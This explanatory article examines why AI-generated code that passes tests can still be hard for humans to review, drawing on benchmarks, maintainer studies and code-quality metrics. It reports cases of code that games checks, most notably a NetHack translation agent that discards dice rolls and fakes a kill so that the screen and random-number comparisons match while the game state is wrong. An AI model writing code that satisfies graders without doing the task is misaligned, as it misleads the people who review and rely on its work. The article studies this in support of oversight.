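# When test pass rates hide differences in AI-generated code that matter for oversight

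## Tests, pull requests and code review

Much AI-generated code now comes from coding agents, which are AI models that read, edit and run code over many steps to complete a software task. Developers and researchers usually judge this code by running tests, which check whether the program gives the right outputs for the inputs they try. But two programs can pass the same tests even though one may be ten times as long as the other, or so tangled that a second programmer cannot work out what it does. Those differences matter to anyone who has to read the code before vouching for it. They also matter to AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under reliable human control and ask whether AI companies should train their models to write code that people can check.

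### Coding agents and the tests they face

A developer gives a coding agent a task in ordinary language and access to a codebase, the files that make up a software project. The agent is a language model running in a loop. The model produces a command, such as opening a file, replacing some lines or running the program. Surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The loop repeats until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on time or text. Such agents are fairly new. According to *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of how it uses AI in its own work, until 2025 its staff mostly had chatbots write short snippets, which they pasted into their editors by hand. Agents now run code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

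Much of the code an agent runs is tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one small part of a program with a known input and compares the output with the right answer. Suppose an online shop charges 5 for shipping and wants to drop the charge on orders of 50 or more. A unit test could call the shipping function with an order of 20 and check that it returns 5. The computer does this in a fraction of a second, and nobody has to read the function.

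Researchers compare models using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that turn such results into a score. SWE-bench, a standard benchmark for software, gives the model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Graders often use hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, because an agent that can see a test can write code that works only for that test. For example, a function that returned 5 whenever the input was exactly 20 would pass the test above but be useless to the shop.

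The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes all the required tests. Code that passes nine of ten required tests counts as a failure, and a six-line fix counts as much as a six-hundred-line one. Anthropic reports that in two years models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it, so the pass rate on this benchmark now does little to distinguish the strongest models.

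### From issue to merge

Outside a benchmark, passing the tests is only part of getting a change accepted. The process usually begins with an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, such as "Orders of 50 or more should ship free." A developer or an agent edits a separate copy of the codebase. The resulting diff shows which lines the change adds and removes, so reviewers don't have to reread the whole program. The developer then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review with a title and description. Automated systems typically run the tests at this point. A reviewer comments on the diff and the author revises the change, and they may repeat this several times. Finally, a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and decides which changes go in, accepts the pull request. The merge adds the change to the shared codebase, and everyone who works from that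 codebase afterwards builds on it.

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, partly in public, so outsiders can examine its pull requests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed 7,524 pull requests from roughly 500 accounts that the Codex project merged between April 2025 and June 2026. It asked AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each diff by hand. It warned the models that line counts are a weak guide, since a 500-line mechanical renaming goes quickly while a 60-line change to subtle logic can take a day.

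Reviewers still have things to check after the tests pass. In a book chapter on its own practice, Google describes three approvals that a change needs. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims, and marks it "looks good to me". An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language checks that the code follows the language's conventions and avoids needless complexity. One person often gives all three approvals. Owners in particular consider whether the code will be hard to maintain, whether it adds to technical debt (the extra work that today's shortcuts create later), and whether the team has the expertise to look after it.

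Google values code review less for catching bugs than for checking that other engineers can understand a change and that it will still make sense as the codebase grows. People read code many more times than they write it, so a change that puzzles one reviewer will puzzle many later readers. This is a company's account of its own experience, not a controlled measurement, and Google acknowledges in the chapter that review slows work down. Still, other guides for reviewers have similar priorities. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* asks reviewers to check whether functions are too complex, whether the code adds functionality that nobody needs and whether it is easy to follow. Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, puts overall design first and asks reviewers to consider whether a change belongs in the codebase or in a separate library.

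Tests cannot take over this work. In the shop example, a diff could pass every test of the shipping charge and also rewrite the login page, which is a problem of scope. It could duplicate a calculation that the program already does elsewhere, which is poor design. It could write customers' addresses to a log that anyone can open, which is a security fault. It could also add an outside library for a job that the project has always done in two lines, which is a bad fit. Developers can write a test for any fault they foresee, but hardly anyone writes one to confirm that a shipping change leaves the login page alone.

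### How tests become a reward

AI companies use tests to train coding models as well as to grade them. The training method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the tests. The model attempts a task, usually in several separate tries, and the training program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes all the required tests and 0 if it fails any. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and the steps in failing attempts less likely. It repeats this over many tasks.

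In one common version, the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If the model makes eight attempts at the shipping task and two pass, the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt is 0.25 below it, and these differences set the direction and strength of the adjustment. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and every difference is 0, so the model learns nothing from the task, even if one solution has four lines and another has four hundred.

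The reward doesn't depend on the code's length or clarity unless someone adds them to the calculation. If T is the test result, 1 or 0, the reward above is R = T. A developer who wanted shorter code could use R = T − λL, where L is the number of lines the change adds and λ is a small penalty per line. Even without such a term, there is some indirect pressure on length and style, because a long attempt may reach a time or length limit before it is finished, and a model trained on human code picks up some human habits of style. AI companies rarely publish their full training methods, so some may already reward more than passing tests.

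*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, an essay about working mostly in Python with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.6, describes a session in which the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them. A pass-or-fail reward might produce this behavior, but one user's report cannot show that it was the cause. The essay also points out that software can check many aspects of code quality automatically, so those aspects could be used in training.

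### Scalable oversight and the share of code that AI writes

Scalable oversight refers to methods that keep human supervision effective as AI output grows in volume and difficulty. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's use of AI to review code, Trębacz (2025) applies this idea to code, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. Trębacz is more worried that agents will produce so much code that people stop understanding what is happening and miss small failures than that a model will introduce a serious error, by accident or on purpose.

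Code is a central case because AI already writes so much of it, especially at the companies that build AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026) reports that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved all the AI-written code.

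Such percentages depend heavily on what the company counts. When Anthropic's chief executive spoke in 2025 of AI writing 90% of code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was more like 50%. The share is lower elsewhere. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* uses estimates by developers at more than 500 organisations of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a Sonar survey that found an average of 42% for 2025, but the survey also counted code that AI had "significantly assisted". Nobody has measured the share across the industry. The steep growth is clearest inside the AI companies.

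Oversight also matters most at those companies, since their code trains and runs the next models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee the agents involved. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the research and development work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1% in February, according to International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026). Humans were in the loop for all of that work, but they have to be able to follow the code to oversee it, and Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck as the volume of code grows.

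### Two functions that pass the same tests

How much work a reviewer has depends partly on how the agent wrote the code. Take the shop's issue again: shipping costs 5, and orders of 50 or more ship free. Three unit tests check that an order of 20 pays 5, that an order of 50 pays 0 and that an order of 80 pays 0. Here is a plain function, in the programming language Python, that passes them:

```python
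def shipping_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

And here is a tangled one:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    limits = [50, 100, 1000]
    state = 1
    for i in range(len(limits)):
        if total < limits[i]:
            state = 0 if i == 0 else 2
            break
    fee = 0
    if state != 2:
        fee = fee + 5
    return fee
```

The tangled function checks its list of limits in turn until it finds one larger than the order. An order of 20 is below 50, the first limit (index 0 in Python), so `state` becomes 0 and the function adds the charge. Orders of 50 and 80 are below 100, so `state` becomes 2 and the function adds nothing. All three tests pass. A benchmark would score the two functions identically, and a test-based reward would give each 1.

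They differ first in size, four lines against eleven. Anyone can count lines, and a machine can do it for free.

Readability is how easily a competent reader can say correctly what the code does. With the plain function, a reader can see in a couple of seconds that shipping is free on an order of 1,200. With the tangled function, the reader has to follow the loop to its end, notice that 1,200 is not below any of the limits, remember that `state` therefore still has its starting value of 1, and see that the function then adds 5. So the tangled function charges for shipping on every order of 1,000 or more, which the issue ruled out. A hidden test would expose the fault only if it included an order that large.

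Maintainability is how easily someone can change the code later without breaking it. Suppose the shop decides that orders under 10 should pay 8. The plain function needs two more lines. In the tangled function, a developer would naturally start by adding 10 to the front of the list. That moves 50 to second place, where the function no longer treats it as the limit for charging, so an order of 20 now ships free. One of the three tests would catch this, but the developer would still have to work out why the test failed.

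Auditability is how likely a reviewer is to find a fault or unwanted behaviour within a fixed time. Given one minute, most reviewers would spot a wrong number in the plain function. Many would miss the fault at 1,000 in the tangled one, particularly in a diff with thirty other functions.

The plain function in this pair is better on all four properties, but code can easily have some of them without the others. The single line `return 5 * (total < 50)` could replace the whole body of the plain function, and a reward that penalised each line would favour it, but the reader has to know that Python treats a true comparison as the number 1. Readable code can also be hard to maintain. If the number 50 also appears in a dozen other files, the plain function is still clear, but anyone who raises the threshold has to find every copy. Readable code can also be wrong. If the rest of the shop's program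 records prices in cents, the plain function would give free shipping on everything from 50 cents up, and a reviewer who sees only the diff could read every line easily without being able to tell.

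## What a passing test shows and what it leaves open

The shop's three unit tests cover orders of 20, 50 and 80, so a program that passes all three charges correctly for those orders. Passing doesn't prove that it charges correctly for an order of 60. It is still decent evidence, because someone trying to program the shop's rule would hardly ever get 50 and 80 right and 60 wrong. But this assumes the author was trying to program the rule, and the evidence is weaker if the author, human or AI, was trying to pass the tests instead.

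### Many programs pass the same tests

Three tests can leave most of a function's behavior unchecked. Suppose an order can be any whole number from 0 to 9,999 and the function can return only 0 or 5. With two possible charges for each of the 10,000 orders, there are 2^10,000 possible price lists. The tests fix the charge for three orders and leave the other 9,997 open, so 2^9,997 price lists pass, and only one of them is the shop's. Testing another order halves the number that pass, but only a test for every possible order would reduce it to one. Most programs take inputs such as text, files or long sequences of clicks, which nobody could test exhaustively.

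Programmers can also write any one of those price lists in endlessly many ways, such as with a single comparison, a loop, or a table of 10,000 entries. So two programs that pass the same tests may differ in behaviour, doing different things on some untested input. If the shop's rule settles what should happen on that input, at least one of them is wrong. Or the programs may differ only in form, doing the same thing on every input. Then they are both right or both wrong, though one may be much harder to check.

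A program p passes n tests if p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i from 1 to n, where xᵢ is a test's input and yᵢ the right output. Two passing programs p and q differ in behaviour if p(x) ≠ q(x) for some other input x, and only in form if p(x) = q(x) for every x. The output must include everything the program does, such as changing files and writing log entries. Otherwise, a program that leaked customers' addresses could count as differing only in form from one that didn't.

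The tangled shipping function was hard to follow and, unlike the plain one, charged for orders of 1,000 or more. If a developer replaces its list of limits, `[50, 100, 1000]`, with `[50, float("inf")]`, where the second entry is infinity, every order of 50 or more falls below the second limit and ships free. The function then gives the same answer as the four-line plain version for every order, so no test of its output can distinguish the two. It still has eleven lines, a loop, and a variable whose values of 0, 1 and 2 nobody has explained.

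More tests, or better ones, can expose a difference in behaviour. Finding a difference in form requires examining the code itself, by counting its lines, asking readers what it does or having a reviewer judge it. The two kinds of difference are connected in practice, because wrong behaviour is harder to notice in tangled code.

### A translated game that matches the screens

*Hunting Zombies* (Bau, 2026) gives a clear case of a difference in behaviour. It examines a contest in which coding agents translate the dungeon game NetHack, 442,901 lines of code, from C into JavaScript. To grade a translation, the contest replays 88 recorded games, half of them public and half secret. After each keystroke, it compares the new program's screen with the original's, for a total of about 22,000 screens. It also compares the calls to the random number generator, which serves as the game's dice. This is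 meant to ensure that every roll matches the original, since a program that skipped one roll would draw different numbers from then on.

In one of the public games, a knight's pony bites a zombie and destroys it. In the original program, the bite reduces the zombie's hit points, a measure of health, from 2 to 0. The program removes the zombie and raises the pony's maximum hit points from 7 to 8 for the victory.

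Florian Brand's agent, which led the contest's category for coding agents in mid-July 2026, handled this moment differently. Its code checks that the attacker is specifically a saddled pony. It rolls the dice for damage and discards the result. It prints the message that the zombie is destroyed, then rolls the dice that should decide how much the pony grows and discards that result too. Then it deletes the zombie, which still has both its hit points, from the list of monsters and leaves the pony at 7.

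The discarded rolls serve no purpose in the game except to keep the sequence of draws in line with the original's. The contest compares two things, that sequence and the screen, and the message and the deletion make the screen match. The code matches the original on both for this recording, but in a longer game the pony would have the wrong health in its next fight. An agent can arrive at code like this by fixing one mismatch after another, without planning to deceive anyone.

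The scores fit this reading. Brand's agent had a nearly perfect score on the public games and a far lower one on the secret games. Owen Lockwood's fourth-place agent did worse on the public games but lost much less on the secret ones. Lockwood had altered the original game to record hidden facts, such as each monster's position and hit points, after every keystroke. His agent's translation had to report the same facts, and a comparison tool stopped at the first disagreement and pointed to the relevant place in the C code. That tool would have failed the pony code at the keystroke when the zombie vanished. In one secret game, Brand's translation put a monster three squares from its correct position, where it sat in the dark for sixty keystrokes without affecting the screen, while Lockwood's had it in the right square throughout.

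The comparison tool may not explain all of the difference in results between the two entries, because Lockwood also gave the agent one C function at a time, with the source attached, and blocked changes that made earlier results worse. The tool also covers only the facts that Lockwood thought to record.

Bau easily understood the pony code once it turned up. Each line is ordinary JavaScript, and no human reviewer would have accepted it. But it was hard to find among about 130,000 lines, which the agent had written in five weeks, at some 3,500 lines on an active day. The code was readable line by line but hard to audit because there was so much of it. Bau concludes that people can't read everything in programs this large, so they should decide which hidden facts have to stay true and build tools that check them.

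### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

The contest involves one unusual program. In a broader study from March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether they would merge AI-written code that had already passed a benchmark's tests.

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for unfair tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three projects that supply 95 of those tasks: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these pull requests, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to find out whether good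 code was failing the tests.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR made allowances for the models by deleting stray debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. It also could not run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader.

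Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR took that rate as the standard for a good patch and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the issues would have an adjusted rate of 50%. Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. The adjusted gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

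The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches for minor reasons about as often as good human ones, which is plausible but hard to verify. The human patches had been revised through rounds of comments, while the models had a single attempt, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that feedback or better instructions would fix many of the problems. It also tried a looser standard, which counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, but the gap hardly changed.

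Maintainers who refused a patch chose between "core functionality" (it didn't solve the issue or had bugs), "breaks other code" (it caused a fault elsewhere) and "code quality" (it was verbose, badly styled or out of line with the project's standards). Many of the refusals were for functional failures that the tests had missed, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how unreadable the code was. Even a code-quality refusal doesn't necessarily mean the code was hard to read, since a patch can ignore a project's naming rules and still be easy to follow.

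The mixture also varied by model, which pass rates alone would not show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its test-passing patches over core functionality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

Acceptance rates also rose over the period, but by 9.6 percentage points a year less than pass rates. This is thin evidence that models were getting better at tests faster than at the rest of the job. The trend is based on only five models, and its standard error is 5.5 points, which leaves it short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the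 trend went in the opposite direction.

METR had compared tests with review in a smaller exercise in 2025, using 18 tasks, one model, and its own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample. The later study has better-qualified reviewers and more data, but anyone can read 17 lines in full, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an agent submits a very long diff.

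All five models are also old now. Claude Opus 5 scores 93.5% and Claude Fable 5 scores 95.9% on the original SWE-bench benchmark, according to a leaderboard from Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies. Maintainers could still prefer one model's patches to another's, even when the two have similar test scores.

Some evidence for mid-2026 comes from Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two solve rates for each model. The "basic" rate leaves out taste. The "tasteful" rate also accounts for a judge's taste score and the design preferences that Snorkel wrote into each task's grading rules. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same basic rate, 39.8% and 39.5%, but their tasteful rates were 25.0% and 17.4%. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of the four models compared,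 56.8%, and the lowest tasteful rate, 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest tasteful rate, 29.1%, and a basic rate of 46.5%.

GPT-5.5 ranks first on the basic rate and last on taste. The tasteful ranking reflects the design preferences of Snorkel, which sells data and evaluation services, and another team's preferences might produce a different order. Still, the near-tie between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 is what one would expect if solving a task and solving it well were partly separate skills.

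### Tests that reject good code

A failed test can also mislead. Suppose the shop's issue doesn't specify a name for the shipping function, and an agent names it `delivery_charge`. A hidden test that calls `shipping_fee` will fail no matter how good the code is.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements or misled the model. Other tests covered so little of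 the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. The model may have passed those with incomplete solutions or by guessing details it wasn't given. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark after the audit.

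How often tests reject valid solutions varies. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. But overly strict tests are still a problem for anyone who cares about the form of the code, because a clean solution can fail merely because it differs from the one the test's author had in mind.

### FrontierCode

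Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built a benchmark to address both kinds of error and to grade form as well. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require before merging a solution.

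Ordinary hidden tests check whether the code works, and the project's own tools check that it builds and follows formatting rules. Cognition adds several less common checks, including one on scope. A task can limit which files the agent touches, how many lines and files it changes, and by how many lines the codebase grows. A language model can also check whether the changes stay within, say, a single function. A scope check would catch the shipping fix that also rewrote the login page.

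FrontierCode also checks the agent's own tests by running them on the old code, where they have to fail. Before the shop introduced free shipping, shipping cost 5 on every order. A new test that checks for a shipping charge of 5 on an order of 20 would pass on the old code, so it doesn't test the change. A test that checks for free shipping on an order of 50 would fail there. This is an easy way to weed out tests that miss the change, though a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that didn't exist yet.

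To handle overly strict tests, Cognition uses a language model to adapt the tests, or sometimes the program, to the names and wording that the agent chose. In the shop example, the model would change `shipping_fee` to `delivery_charge` in the test. The adapted tests then run as usual. Finally, a language model follows written instructions to score the diff on qualities that tests can't capture, such as readability and fit with the project's design.

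Each criterion is either blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is something a maintainer would insist on, such as correct behaviour or a limit on scope. If a solution misses one, its score is zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Lu and colleagues list readability and style among the non-blocking qualities, so code can score high on FrontierCode even if reviewers would find it hard to read. For example, if readability has a weight of 1 out of a total of 10, a solution that meets every criterion except readability scores 90%.

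The task writers test the rubrics by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, and then trying to write a good solution that the rubric wrongly rejects. Cognition puts its rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% below that of SWE-Bench Pro. The company made this comparison itself and has a commercial interest in how coding agents rank. It also keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn the answers, which means outsiders can't check most of the grading.

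One task that Cognition has published comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The program printed warnings from many places in its code, and the agent had to create one helper, `LOG_WARNING`, to print them all. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper, as in this simplified version:

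```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Existing links may break.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Existing links may break.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, so no test of the current program's output could separate them. They are also the same length and about equally easy to read, but the model's version is harder to maintain. If a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` so that warnings go to a file, the model's version will send the first line of the message to the file and leave the second on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion, so the model's solution got zero. That was strict, because the task description said to use the helper wherever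 the program printed "warning:" followed by a message, and a developer could fairly take that to mean only the line with the prefix. Other maintainers might have merged the patch with a comment.

Cognition ran each model five times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort and reported the score from the model's best level. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which Cognition calls Diamond. If every task counts equally, it scored about 87% on the easiest 50, so difficulty varied widely. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Wu reported in *A new top scorer just one day after our benchmark released!* that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken Opus 4.8 with 29.3% on Diamond.

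A model can also score well without writing good code by consulting internet sources that contain the solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that in version 1.1, Cognition gives zero to any run it flags for doing this. The models work through different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so part of a model's score may be due to the software around it.

By October 2026 many models had bunched together on version 1.1. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files on average. The scores spread out:

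| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 11 points to about 28. Claude Opus 5.5 kept more than four-fifths of its score, while Kimi K3 kept only two-fifths. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and says Sol nearly matches Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

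The wider spread may be partly a result of arithmetic, so it doesn't prove that the leading models write much cleaner code than the rest. A model that meets each blocking criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all ten criteria in 74% of attempts and all fourteen in 65%. For a model that meets each one 90% of the time, the figures are 35% and 23%. The four extra criteria eliminate about a third of the weaker model's successes and about an eighth of the stronger one's, whatever the criteria measure.

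Much of what Cognition added is also about behaviour. Version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting correctness conditions that nobody states but that an agent should work out from the request and the existing code. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the program when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and a thorough agent will fix both. In the shop, a thorough agent would notice that the mobile app calculates shipping separately and still charges 5 on an order of 50. An agent that missed this would leave a program that runs but charges the wrong price, even if its diff was short and clear.

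## How much code agents write for the same task

Size is the easiest difference in form to measure, but there are several things to count, and which of two changes is bigger sometimes depends on the choice.

### What to count

Suppose the shop's function originally charged everyone for shipping and had two lines, one that names the function and one that reads `return 5`. The plain fix for free shipping adds two lines and deletes none, while the tangled fix adds ten and deletes one. Changed lines are the lines added plus the lines deleted, and net growth is the lines added minus the lines deleted. The plain fix has 2 changed lines and a net growth of 2, which brings the function to 4 lines. The tangled fix has 11 changed lines and a net growth of 9, which brings it to 11 lines.

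All three measures rank these fixes the same way, but they diverge when a change replaces existing code. If an agent rewrites an entire 400-line file without making it longer, the net growth is zero, but the reviewer has 800 changed lines to read, 400 deleted and 400 added. None of the three shows how hard the lines are to read, and all of them depend on whether the count includes tests, documentation and tool-generated files.

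Duplicated lines repeat code from elsewhere in the same program, usually because someone copied it. Counting them misses other kinds of waste, such as writing code to find the larger of two numbers when Python has a built-in function for that. Verbosity covers both. However, a verbosity score depends on a hand-written list of wasteful patterns, and it misses code that is tidy but unnecessary. If an agent added 300 well-written lines to the shipping fix for a loyalty scheme that nobody requested, its verbosity could be zero.

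### SlopCodeBench

SlopCodeBench (2026), led by Gabriel Orlanski of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measures how code changes as an agent keeps adding to it. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. At the second checkpoint the tool must also handle JavaScript and C++, and at the third it must match code by its structure. The agent sees the new requirements and some examples, and hidden tests check the program's output. The agent chooses how to organise the program internally. It extends its own earlier code each time, so if an early design is poor, it must either build on it or rewrite it.

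The benchmark reports two measures of quality. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public page for the benchmark, which Snorkel helps to fund, defines verbosity as

V = |F ∪ C| / L

where F is the set of lines that match a wasteful pattern, C is the set of cloned lines and L is the number of lines in the program. If a 100-line program has 20 flagged lines and 15 cloned ones, and 5 lines are both, its verbosity is 30/100, or 0.30.

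The other measure, structural erosion, is about complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of decision points in a function plus one. The plain shipping function has a single `if`, so its complexity is 2. The tangled one has a loop, two `if` statements and a conditional expression, so its complexity is 5. SlopCodeBench gives each function a "mass", which is its complexity times the square root of its length:

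mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC stands for source lines of code. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has three functions. One has a complexity of 20 and 64 lines, so its mass is 20 × 8 = 160. The other two each have a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 5 × 4 = 20. Only the first is above the threshold, so erosion is 160/200 = 0.8. If a developer split the big function into four smaller ones, each with a complexity of about 6, erosion would fall to zero even though the program still made all the same decisions. Erosion is also zero for both shipping functions, so the measure would not distinguish them.

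The team ran 15 models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. No model solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints on the strict count, where a checkpoint counts only if the model also solved all the earlier ones in that problem. Verbosity rose during 75.5% of the runs and erosion during 77%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

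On a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over the next eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the model had replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with a hand-written loop, in which each of seven options had its own pair of nearly identical branches. Verbosity typically grew through this kind of repetition. Across all the runs, duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%. Orlanski describes the same habit in *agent copy pasta*, which covers an earlier version of the benchmark where agents kept making large additions to a few functions in a single file.

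The team also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Their code had an average verbosity of 0.19 and an average erosion of 0.34, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' code. This comparison doesn't show how human programmers would have done on the same 36 problems, because they do different jobs from the agents' programs. The projects include web frameworks and scientific libraries that people have revised for years, whereas the agents wrote each program from scratch, with a prompt that told them they only needed to solve the specification.

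The trends in agent and human code differ more clearly for erosion than for verbosity. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects, not far below the agents' 75.5%, while erosion rose in 53%. Agents' verbosity grew about seven times as much per checkpoint as the human projects' did per sampled commit (a saved change), but a checkpoint adds a whole set of new requirements, while a commit may change only a few lines. High verbosity can also be deliberate. The machine-learning library transformers scores 0.451, above the agents' average, because its maintainers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

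It is also unclear how much erosion harms the agents' later work. Erosion had almost no correlation with passing the next checkpoint (−0.018). Line count had a stronger correlation with passing (−0.212) and a correlation of 0.502 with the next checkpoint's cost. These correlations are probably partly due to programs being longest at the late checkpoints, which would be harder anyway.

### Equal solve rates, different verbosity

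GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each solved 10.7% of the checkpoints on the strict count. GPT-5.4's code had a verbosity of 0.33 and Kimi's had 0.51, so about half of Kimi's lines were redundant by this definition. The two models were less evenly matched on the tests of core features alone, where GPT-5.4 passed 62.8% of checkpoints and Kimi passed 51.0%. Both failed most checkpoints on the strict count, so most of the code in this comparison didn't fully work.

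The exact verbosity scores also depend on the list of patterns. An older leaderboard from Snorkel AI scores the same two runs at 0.273 and 0.399. Kimi's code is still roughly one and a half times as verbose as the other model's, so the comparison between models is more reliable than either score.

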